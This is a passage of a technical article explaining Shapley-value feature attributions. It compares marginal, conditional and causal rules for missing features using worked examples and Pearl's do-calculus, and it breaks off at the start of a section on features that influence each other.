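# When interventional and marginal feature attributions coincide: common causes, causal influence and selection among input features

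## Feature attributions and what they do with missing features

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes the difference between the model's output for one case, such as a risk score, and its average output, and divides that difference among the input features, giving each a positive or negative share. People use attributions to debug and audit models and to give reasons for decisions that affect someone. The shares are usually Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the method to model predictions in 2010, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) recount in *shapr*. It became widely known only when Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) framework in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*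 and released a Python package for it.

Calculating one feature's share requires knowing what the model would return if that feature were known and some of the others were not. Most models need a complete input, so something has to replace the missing values. When the features are correlated, more than one replacement is defensible, and different choices can give different shares for the same model and case.

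### The Shapley value

A toy model forecasts how many bikes people will hire from a rental station in a half-day. Its two yes-or-no features are whether the weather is dry and whether the half-day is an afternoon. The forecast is 0 in wet weather, 20 on a dry morning and 60 on a dry afternoon. Suppose for now that half of all half-days are dry and that the weather is independent of the time of day. The four combinations are then equally common, and the average forecast is 20. The case to explain is a dry afternoon, where the forecast is 40 bikes above average and the attributions divide that difference between the two features.

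We now fix the features one at a time, starting with the weather. Fixing it as dry raises the expected forecast from 20 to 40, because dry half-days are equally often mornings and afternoons. Fixing the time of day as afternoon then raises it from 40 to 60, so each feature contributes 20 in this order. If we fix the afternoon first, the expected forecast rises from 20 to 30, and the dry weather then adds the remaining 30. The contributions depend on the order because the features interact, with the time of day affecting the forecast only in dry weather. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which is 25 for dry weather and 15 for the afternoon.

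For the general case, let $N$ be the set of $n$ features. A coalition $S$ is a set of features fixed at their values in the case being explained, and the value function $v(S)$ is the expected model output when those features are fixed. A feature's contribution within an order is the change in $v$ at the moment it joins the features already fixed. Averaging over all $n!$ orders, and collecting the orders in which the same coalition comes first, gives

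$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. Each such ordering lists the members of $S$ in any order, then $i$, then the remaining features in any order.

Within any single order, the intermediate values cancel, so the contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the prediction minus the average prediction. Averaging over orders preserves this sum. This property is called efficiency, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's terminology. It holds on whatever scale is being explained. For a classifier built with the tree library XGBoost, for example, SHAP by default divides up the log-odds rather than the probability.

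Shapley values have three other properties. Two features that change $v$ by the same amount whichever coalition they join get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero (null player). The shares for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of the separate shares (linearity). Shapley proved that no other division has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the reason in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In a game whose value is 1 when every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, players outside $T$ must get nothing and players inside must split the 1 equally. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its shares.

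These properties concern $v$, not the model $f$. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. If the first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, then for the input (2, 2) the shares are $1-p$ and $1-q$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the shares are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats its two inputs identically. Other researchers had taken this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and his co-authors answer that a value far from its mean does more to push the output away from its mean, and that symmetry is a condition on $v$, not on $f$. This answer seems right, and it implies that the uniqueness theorem picks out one division once $v$ is given but doesn't help in choosing $v$.

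### Three rules for the features left out

One way to define $v(S)$ is to train a separate model on every subset of features. Lundberg and Lee list this older method as Shapley regression values. It needs up to $2^n$ models, and the attributions describe all of these models together instead of the single model the user wanted explained.

Another way is to replace each missing feature with a fixed reference value, but the attributions then depend heavily on the reference. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets a Shapley value of one half, but with (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit because the first has the same value in the input and the reference.

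SHAP and the methods derived from it keep a single model and average its output over possible values of the left-out features $X_{\bar S}$. The literature has three main candidates for the distribution to average over.

| Rule | Where the left-out features come from | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | their joint distribution $P(X_{\bar S})$, ignoring the fixed values | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ |
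| Conditional | their distribution among cases with the fixed values, $P(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ |
| Causal | the distribution that would follow if someone set the fixed values, $P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S))$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ |

In the bike example, all three rules agree. Suppose the weather is fixed as dry and the time of day is left out. The marginal rule draws the time of day from all half-days, half of which are afternoons. The conditional rule draws it only from dry half-days, but half of those are also afternoons because the features are independent. The causal rule draws it from the half-days that would occur if someone made the weather dry, and half of those would still be afternoons. The value is therefore 40 under every rule. By the same reasoning, fixing the time of day as afternoon gives 30 under every rule, so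 the shares remain 25 and 15.

Under any rule for missing features, $v$ is the average prediction when no features are fixed and the prediction itself when all are fixed. So marginal, conditional and causal attributions always add up to the same total, even when features are correlated. The SHAP package has a built-in check that attributions sum to the model's output. This check can detect computational errors, but not whether someone chose the wrong rule for their question.

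### Seeing a value and setting it

The $do$ in the third row comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It only makes sense with a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph with four variables: age, education, seniority and salary. This graph contains the three patterns that matter here.

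- Age influences both education and seniority, so it is a common cause of the two. Dependence that arises in this way is confounding. Age is an input to their salary model, but often the common cause is something the model never receives.
- Education influences seniority, which in turn influences salary. Seniority is a mediator: part of what education does to salary passes through it.
- Salary is a common effect, a node where several arrows meet. Unlike the other two patterns, a common effect creates no dependence between its causes by itself. It does so once somebody selects cases by it. Among people on the same salary, those with less education will tend to have more seniority.

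*Seeing* that a variable has some value means selecting the cases where it took that value. Those cases may differ from the rest in other ways, including in what caused the value. *Setting* the variable means overriding its causes. Parafita and colleagues define $do(X = x)$ as replacing the mechanism that normally produces $X$ with the assignment of $x$. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into $X$ and keeps every arrow out of it, so the change can affect variables that $X$ causes but not those that cause $X$.

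Consider what each rule does with the coalition that contains only education. The marginal rule draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, as though a degree had no bearing on anyone's seniority. The conditional rule draws both from people who hold the degree. That lets education act on seniority, but it shifts age as well, and granting people degrees does not change how old they are. The causal rule draws age from the whole workforce and then seniority from people of that age with that education:

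$$P(\text{age}, \text{seniority} \mid do(\text{education})) = P(\text{age})\,P(\text{seniority} \mid \text{age}, \text{education}).$$

The bike model shows the size of the difference. If the forecasts stay the same but 80% of afternoons and 20% of mornings are dry, half of all half-days are still dry, but the time of day now influences the weather, and not the reverse. The average forecast becomes 26, which leaves 34 bikes to divide among the features on a dry afternoon.

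If we *see* that it is dry, the chance that it is afternoon is 80%, and the expected forecast is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52. If we *set* the weather to dry, half of the half-days would still be mornings, and the expected forecast would be 40. Seeing that it is afternoon and setting it to afternoon give the same result, because the time of day has no causes in this graph. Either way, dry weather is 80% likely and the expected forecast is 0.8 × 60 = 48. The marginal rule ignores the influence of the time of day on the weather and gives 30.

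| Rule | $v$(dry) | $v$(afternoon) | Share of dry weather | Share of afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 40 | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| Conditional | 52 | 48 | 19 | 15 |
| Causal | 40 | 48 | 13 | 21 |

The marginal and conditional rules both give the weather the larger share. The causal rule gives the larger share to the afternoon, because the afternoon receives credit for the dry weather it tends to bring.

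With a common cause the result is different. Janzing and colleagues draw a graph in which an unobserved variable $Z$ influences three features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and all three influence an outcome $Y$. The features are correlated, possibly very strongly. Setting $X_1$ cuts its link to $Z$ and leaves $Z$, and therefore $X_2$ and $X_3$, as they were:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\; dx_2\, dx_3.$$

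The density on the right is $p(x_2, x_3)$, whereas observing $X_1$ without intervening would give $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$. If $Y$ is the output of a model, the right-hand side is the marginal value of the coalition $\{1\}$, and it can be computed without measuring $Z$. The intervention does not act on $X_2$ or $X_3$, so they remain dependent on each other.

### What "interventional" refers to

The SHAP package's explainer for tree-based models has an option called "interventional", a name that will probably mislead readers. The developers write in the documentation that the option handles dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and they cite Janzing and colleagues. The option computes marginal Shapley values by averaging the model's output over a background dataset that the user supplies. It is called interventional because Janzing and colleagues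 have in mind an intervention on the numbers fed into the model, not on the things in the world that those numbers describe, and changing one input to a program does not alter the others.

Much of the literature uses the term in the same way. Sarpong and Commey label the marginal value function "interventional", and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) does too, adding that it is the most common choice. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts "interventional" values with "observational" ones, which are the conditional values. An appendix to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) equates the marginal rule with an intervention in a causal graph that has no dependencies between features. That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, as the graph with the hidden $Z$ shows.

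In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use "causal" for attributions that account for how intervening on one feature affects others. They chose the term because "interventional" already referred to a method that ignores those effects. Parafita and colleagues use "do-Shapley values", which also rely on the do-operator but are defined for an outcome $Y$ that may be a quantity in the world rather than a model's output.

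"Marginal" has two meanings. In the table of rules above, it means drawing the left-out features from their joint distribution, so they keep their correlations with one another. Some authors instead draw each left-out feature separately. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) records the names "plain" and "interventional" SHAP for this second version, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* calls it "joint-marginal", although that name sounds more like the first. The two versions can differ whenever two correlated features are left out together, which in a two-feature model happens when nothing is fixed. In the bike example with 80% of afternoons dry, separate draws give a starting value of 20, while the average forecast is 26. The shares become 25 and 15 instead of 22 and 12, so they add up to 40 when there are only 34 bikes to share out. Under a hidden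 common cause, only the joint draw is sure to match the intervention, because $X_2$ and $X_3$ stay correlated after someone sets $X_1$.

Even the term "SHAP value" is ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation but estimated them by assuming independent features, which makes the estimates marginal. The safest terms are those in the table of rules ("marginal", "conditional" and "causal"), with "interventional" used only when quoting software and papers that use it.

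Most people who compute feature attributions get marginal values, even if they believe otherwise. The most common software packages take the marginal approach, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), and Jullum and colleagues find that almost all of the packages they review compute only marginal values. Much of the reason is that marginal values are easier to compute, since they need only the model and some background rows to plug into it (SHAP's developers suggest 100 to 1,000). Conditional values require an estimate of how the left-out features are distributed given the fixed ones, for every coalition used in the calculation. Causal values require, in addition, some knowledge of which features influence which.

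An analyst with correlated features will usually have marginal values, which are easy to compute, and would like to interpret them as the effect of changing a feature on the prediction. This interpretation is correct if the correlation comes from a hidden common cause, as in Janzing and colleagues' setting. It is badly wrong in the bike example, where the marginal value for the afternoon is 12 bikes and the causal value is 21. A correlation coefficient does not distinguish the two situations. When can marginal values be interpreted causally?

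## Choosing whether to intervene on the model's inputs or on the world

The choice between the marginal and the causal value function depends on whether the intervention changes the model's input or the world. In the bike example, "afternoon" is both a fact about a half-day and a number that the forecasting program receives. Take the version in which 80% of afternoons and 20% of mornings are dry, and suppose that a software fault labels every half-day an afternoon. The weather data are unaffected, so half of the half-days are still dry and the average forecast becomes 30, which the marginal value function gives correctly. If the operator instead opens the station only in the afternoon, 80% of its half-days are dry and the average forecast becomes 48, so the causal value function is the right one to use.

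### The case for intervening on the inputs

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values by separating two meanings of "feature": the true feature $\tilde X_j$ of an object and the copy $X_j$ that enters the algorithm. In their causal graph, each true feature has an arrow to its copy, and each copy has an arrow to $Y$, the algorithm's output rather than a quantity in the outside world. There are no arrows between the copies.

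1. Ordinarily each copy equals its true feature. An intervention that sets the copies in $S$ to the values $x_S$ cuts the arrows leading into those copies.
2. The true features are causes of the copies, so changing a copy does not affect them. The copies outside $S$ still match their true features and keep their usual joint distribution, $P(X_{\bar S})$.
3. The algorithm calculates its output from the chosen values and the undisturbed copies, which gives

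$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The derivation requires knowing only that inputs cause outputs, not how the true features influence one another. The true features play the role that the hidden variable $Z$ played earlier, because all dependence among the copies comes from upstream of them. On this reading, causal and marginal attributions coincide for every model and dataset. They can differ only when the interventions are on the true features.

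Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that Datta, Sen and Zick made much the same case in 2016. Their own paper addresses a mismatch in SHAP, which is defined with conditional expectations but estimated with marginal ones. They conclude that the estimates were right and the definition was wrong, and they wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

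Their main example is a model that ignores one of two identical features. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where the two features are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The average output is 1/2 and the output at (1, 1) is 1, so the difference to divide between the features at that input is 1/2.

| Features fixed at 1 | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
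| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, observing $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$. Fixing $x_2$ first therefore raises the value by 1/2 and fixing it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Under the marginal rule, fixing $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is 0 and that of $x_1$ is 1/2.

The attribution of 1/4 is consistent with the null-player property, because $x_2$ changes the conditional $v$. But Janzing and colleagues argue that people care whether $f$ uses a feature, and marginal values are always zero for a feature that $f$ ignores. The example shows that conditional values are a poor guide to which features the algorithm uses, though 1/4 may still be useful for other purposes. Someone who learns $x_2$ can predict the output exactly, and if $x_2$ controls $x_1$ in the world, changing $x_2$ would change the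 prediction.

### Experiments with a built-in answer

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two rules on linear models, where they take the correct attribution for feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean. They compared this benchmark with marginal values from the SHAP package and conditional values from the R package shapr. They drew Gaussian features with random covariances and did 1,000 runs with three features, one of which had a zero coefficient, and again with ten features, three of which had zero coefficients.

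They then used the Human Activity Recognition data, which has 10,299 cases with 561 features derived from smartphone sensors. In each of 1,000 runs they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three, and explained a randomly chosen case. Histograms of the errors show the marginal values closer to the benchmark in all three settings. In the simulations, the most precise marginal results came from the features with zero coefficients.

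This is weaker evidence than it looks, because for a linear model the benchmark is the marginal Shapley value. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* states this identity, which implies that marginal estimates can differ from the benchmark only through sampling error. Conditional values differ from it because they measure something else. The simulations in that paper include the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with standard normal features. At the input (1, 1, 1), the marginal values are 1, 2 and 3 however strong the correlations are. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6, so even a perfect estimator of conditional values would fail the benchmark.

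The activity data also can't help us choose between the two kinds of intervention. Janzing and colleagues point out that the activity a person was performing, such as walking, is a common cause of the sensor features. If it accounts for all of the dependence among them, marginal values are correct for both kinds of intervention, as they are for the features that share the hidden cause $Z$.

### The case for intervening on the world

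Heskes and colleagues accept the derivation but ask a different question. They decline to separate features from inputs because, in their view, people who ask for an explanation reason about causes in the world. Their main complaint is that marginal values leave out indirect effects. Fixing a feature can change the prediction directly, because the model receives the new value, and indirectly, because the features not yet fixed respond. The marginal rule always draws those other features from the same distribution, so it cannot capture their response.

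In the bike example, the afternoon's causal share of 21 bikes is the sum of a direct effect of 12, which is its marginal share, and an indirect effect of 9 through the weather. A root cause that acts only through other features can get no marginal share at all. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a genetic marker, whose marginal value would be zero in any model that uses only the symptoms further down the causal chain.

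Heskes and colleagues also compare two days, one in autumn and one in winter, both at 13 degrees Celsius. A model of bike rentals that relies on temperature and ignores the season predicts the same number for both days, and the marginal values for the two predictions are identical. Yet 13 degrees is mild for winter and cool for autumn. They draw on norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal in the circumstances, and argue that marginal values use a very crude idea of what is normal.

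That may well describe how people think, but Heskes and colleagues support it with psychological theory, not a user test. The user study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* left out causal values as too demanding for systems that must respond within milliseconds. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or with none. No kind reliably improved their accuracy. Participants found explanations clearest when the method drew each left-out feature separately, with about 1.5 times the average odds of a "clear" rating. Conditional values raised the odds of higher confidence by 58% compared with no explanation, but the odds of a correct decision stayed the same. This gives some reason to worry about how persuasive conditional values are. There is no evidence yet on whether causal values help people make decisions.

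### Debugging, recourse and science

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the right value function depends on the application. The paper compares only marginal and conditional values, but its examples also help in choosing whether to intervene on the model's inputs or on the world.

Its loan experiment used a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, would default. For each applicant, the experimenters ranked the features by their marginal or conditional Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their dataset means, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each step. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The paper shows this in curves averaged over applicants but gives no figure for the difference.

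This result follows from algebra alone. A logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so the marginal value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\mu_i$ its mean. Setting that input to its mean while holding the others fixed lowers the log-odds by this amount. No ranking can therefore lower the log-odds faster than one that orders the features from the largest value to the smallest.

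The experiment does illustrate why marginal values suit debugging. A developer wants to know what the program does with the numbers it receives, so a feature that the program ignores should get zero. Real faults, such as a stuck sensor or a mislabelled column, also change an input without changing the world. Auditors sometimes want an ignored feature to get credit. The same paper describes a linear model trained on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under the conditional rule because it correlates with the inputs. An auditor could use this to check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers removed, though the paper acknowledges that an ordinary correlation analysis would also work.

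The paper is much less convincing when it presents the loan experiment as help for rejected applicants who want to know what to change, a problem known as **recourse**. The features include the applicant's age, the number of open bank accounts and the amount requested. Applicants cannot change their age, and someone who takes a better-paid job may also pay off debts, which changes several inputs together. An applicant who changes one input and nothing else has most likely misreported it. Recourse concerns an intervention in the world, so causal values, which the experiment did not include, are closer to what the applicant needs.

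Even causal Shapley values are only a rough guide for the applicant, who wants to know what the model would output if they made one particular change, given everything else about them. These values compare fixing a feature at its present value with leaving it open, averaged over all orders in which the other features might be fixed.

Scientific explanation usually concerns a third quantity, the outcome itself. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ice cream sales and drownings. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, raising the sales figure in the input raises the prediction. A successful advertising campaign for ice cream would also raise the prediction, but neither change would cause more drownings. Causal Shapley values, like marginal ones, explain the prediction $f$, and a change in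 the prediction is informative about the outcome only under further assumptions.

Cheng and colleagues work out what those assumptions are for a simple measure of input changes. They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in the model, hold the other inputs fixed, and average the change in the prediction over a dataset. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

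- the model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features precisely;
- the independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies;
- there are no unobserved variables;
- no feature is itself an effect of the outcome.

The third condition will often fail. If an unobserved direct cause has a measured cause or effect among the features, that feature acts as a proxy for it, as ice cream sales could for hot weather, and some false positives become possible. If the unobserved cause has neither, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the measure has no causal interpretation. Even when every condition holds, the theorem identifies only direct causes and misses the root causes that concern Heskes and colleagues.

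Conditional values can be useful earlier in research, when the aim is to list candidates to test. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of their expression levels plus noise. It then fitted a lasso, a regression method that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional rule gives some credit to the dropped genes. The marginal ranking also improved when an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, replaced the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. The conditional rule was therefore compensating for the lasso's tendency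 to drop correlated genes, and it cannot distinguish a causal gene from one that is merely correlated with it.

Researchers still disagree about the default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) recommends conditional values for finding which features carry information about the prediction, and contrasts this with asking about the effect of an intervention. This distinction seems right. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and calls the conditional formulation standard, even though most software computes marginal values. Sarpong and Commey treat the value function as a modelling choice that every study should report, and warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

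### Inputs that could not occur

Marginal values have a weakness even for people who only want to understand the algorithm. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6. The marginal rule fixes the first two and draws the third from the whole dataset, so almost every row it feeds to the model is impossible. The model never saw such rows in training, and its output for them may be arbitrary. Jullum and colleagues consider marginal values misleading for the same reason when features depend strongly on one another.

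The two identical features are an extreme case. Because they always agree, each model below makes the same prediction as $f = x_1$ on real data, so no test on that data could tell the four apart.

| Model | Marginal shares at (1, 1) | Conditional shares at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ | 5.5 and −5 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

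The marginal shares differ because the rule also evaluates the models at (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the last row, it assigns two large opposing influences to a model that has only ever output 0 or 1 on real cases. A defender of marginal values can answer that the four programs really are different and that a broken sensor would reveal it, which is a good answer for someone worried about broken sensors.

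Dishonest developers can exploit this sensitivity. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but not for the artificial rows that SHAP generates. The attributions then make the classifiers look fair.

Switching to conditional values avoids the artificial rows, but it requires extra modelling and lets redundant columns change the answer. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. In the first bike example, where weather and time of day are independent, the shares are 25 bikes for dry weather and 15 for the afternoon. Suppose someone adds a second column that duplicates the time of day, without changing the forecasts or the half-days. The conditional shares become 26.7 for the weather and 6.7 for each copy of the afternoon, so the weather gains 1.7 bikes. Kumar and colleagues warn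 that, for this reason, two fairness audits of the same function could produce different results if only one counted a perfect stand-in for the sensitive feature as a separate feature.

Two of Janzing's co-authors later helped to develop a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the intervention but discard the unrealistic rows that it generates. Their value function, ManifoldShap, is

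$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}],$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region of realistic inputs, for example all points where the density of the data exceeds some threshold. The intervention can be on the inputs or on the world. In practice, the analyst trains a classifier to recognise realistic rows, generates rows as usual, and averages the model's output over those that pass. Changes to the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ then have no effect on the attributions. The shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction within $\mathcal{Z}$, so the total can differ slightly from the usual one.

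Taufiq and colleagues tested this on a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores a second feature whose correlation with the first is 0.85. They explained 500 cases and counted how often each method ranked the unused feature first. Unrestricted interventional values never ranked it first, ManifoldShap did in 4% of cases, and conditional values did in more than 30%. They then changed the model so that it depended strongly on the second feature, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. The unrestricted values now ranked the second feature first in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did in about 10%.

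They also repeated the fairness attack on the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their classifier used only race on realistic inputs and only two made-up columns on unrealistic ones. Marginal values ranked a made-up column first more often than they ranked race first. Conditional values did too, because the made-up columns correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first.

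The 4% in the first test results from the restriction. Taufiq and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a smaller region protects better against odd behaviour outside the data but moves the attributions further from the effect of the intervention. They add that this gap is largest when the realistic inputs fill only a small part of the input space. The identical features are an extreme case. Suppose someone sets $x_2 = 1$ and draws $x_1$ at random. The restriction discards every row with $x_1 = 0$, so the expected output rises to 1 and the unused feature gets 1/4, as it does under the conditional rule.

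Whether it makes sense to discard those rows depends on why the features agree. If one is calculated from the other, as in the product example, no event in the world could make them differ, so the discarded rows are meaningless. If a hidden common cause makes them agree, setting $x_2$ in the world would not change $x_1$. The rows where they differ are then rare only because nobody has intervened yet, and discarding them removes the cases that the intervention would produce.

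## One correlation, four causal explanations, different attributions

When the intervention is in the world, the attributions depend on why the features are correlated. Heskes and colleagues show this with four causal models of two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. All four produce the same joint distribution, so no amount of observational data on the two features can distinguish them.

| Model | Structure | Example |
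|---|---|---|
| Chain | $X_1 \to X_2$ | Season influences temperature, in a model of bike rentals |
| Fork | $X_2 \to X_1$ | Season is now $X_2$ and temperature $X_1$, in a model of hotel occupancy |
| Common cause | $X_1 \leftarrow Z \to X_2$, with $Z$ unobserved | A genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnoea |
| Mutual interaction | $X_1$ and $X_2$ influence each other | Obesity worsens sleep apnoea, which in turn worsens obesity |

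The model to explain is $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$, which ignores $X_1$. Both features have mean zero, and $\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1] = \alpha x_1$. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, and take a case with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. The prediction is 6 and the average prediction is 0, which leaves 6 to divide between the features.

Most of the calculation is the same whichever value function we use. With nothing fixed, $v(\varnothing) = 0$. Once $X_2$ is fixed the model has everything it needs, so $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ are both 6. Only $v(\{1\})$ can vary. It equals twice the expected value of $X_2$ when $X_1$ is fixed at 2, and averaging over the two orders gives

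$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}v(\{1\}), \qquad \phi_2 = 6 - \tfrac{1}{2}v(\{1\}).$$

The marginal rule leaves the mean of $X_2$ at 0, so $v(\{1\}) = 0$ and the shares are (0, 6). Under the conditional rule, the mean of $X_2$ among cases with $x_1 = 2$ is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so $v(\{1\}) = 2$ and the shares are (1, 5). Neither calculation uses the causal structure, so both results hold for all four models. The causal rule needs $\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid do(X_1 = 2)]$, the mean of $X_2$ after someone sets $X_1$ to 2.

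### Two rules for removing the do-operator

Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. Rule 1 adds or drops observations. Rules 2 and 3 can remove an intervention, which turns a question about an experiment into one we can answer with ordinary data.

Both rules depend on paths in the causal graph. A path is a sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and it can make the variables dependent unless it is blocked. Observing a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless both adjacent arrows point to that variable. In that case the variable is a common effect, and it blocks the path until someone observes it.

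Let $A$ be the variables whose distribution we want and $B$ the variables that someone sets. There may also be other variables $C$ that someone sets and variables $D$ that we observe. In the notation of Pearl (2012) in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, a line over a variable deletes the arrows into it from the graph $G$, and a line under it deletes the arrows out of it. Rule 2 gives the condition under which setting $B$ is equivalent to observing it:

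$$P(a \mid do(b), do(c), d) = P(a \mid b, do(c), d) \quad \text{if } A \perp B \mid C, D \text{ in } G_{\overline{C}\,\underline{B}}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means that no open path remains. Deleting the arrows out of $B$ removes every effect that $B$ has. If a path to $A$ is still open, some of the observed dependence comes from another source, such as a common cause. If no path is open, all of the observed dependence is due to the effect of $B$.

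Rule 3 gives the condition under which setting $B$ makes no difference to $A$:

$$P(a \mid do(b), do(c), d) = P(a \mid do(c), d) \quad \text{if } A \perp B \mid C, D \text{ in } G_{\overline{C}\,\overline{B(D)}}.$$

$B(D)$ contains the members of $B$ that have no influence, direct or indirect, on any member of $D$ once the arrows into $C$ are deleted. When nothing is observed, $B(D)$ is all of $B$. An intervention on $B$ deletes the arrows into $B$, so if no open path is left afterwards, the intervention cannot affect $A$.

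With two features, $C$ and $D$ are empty and the rules simplify. Setting $X_1$ is the same as observing it if removing the arrows *out of* $X_1$ leaves no path between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Setting $X_1$ has no effect on $X_2$ if removing the arrows *into* $X_1$ leaves no path between them.

| Model | Path left without arrows out of $X_1$? | Path left without arrows into $X_1$? | Result | $\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid do(X_1 = 2)]$ |
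|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | No | Yes | Rule 2: $P(x_2 \mid do(x_1)) = P(x_2 \mid x_1)$ | 1 |
| Fork | Yes | No | Rule 3: $P(x_2 \mid do(x_1)) = P(x_2)$ | 0 |
| Common cause | Yes, through $Z$ | No | Rule 3: $P(x_2 \mid do(x_1)) = P(x_2)$ | 0 |

The chain therefore has causal shares of (1, 5), and the fork and the common cause have (0, 6).

Neither rule applies if $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and a hidden cause also influences both. Removing the arrows out of $X_1$ leaves the path through the hidden cause, and removing the arrows into $X_1$ leaves the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$. Sijben notes in her master's thesis, *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning* (2020), that her algorithm typically fails in this situation. In the numerical example, the share of $X_1$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how much of the slope of 0.5 is causal. It could fall outside that range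 if the hidden cause and the direct influence work in opposite directions.

### Features that influence each other

Mutual interaction is harder because the arrows no longer have a single direction. Heskes and colleagues rely on *Chain graph models and their causal interpretations* (Lauritzen and Richardson, 2002), which explains what an undirected link between two variables can mean. Lauritzen and Richardson interpret the data as a snapshot of a feedback process that has reached equilibrium.

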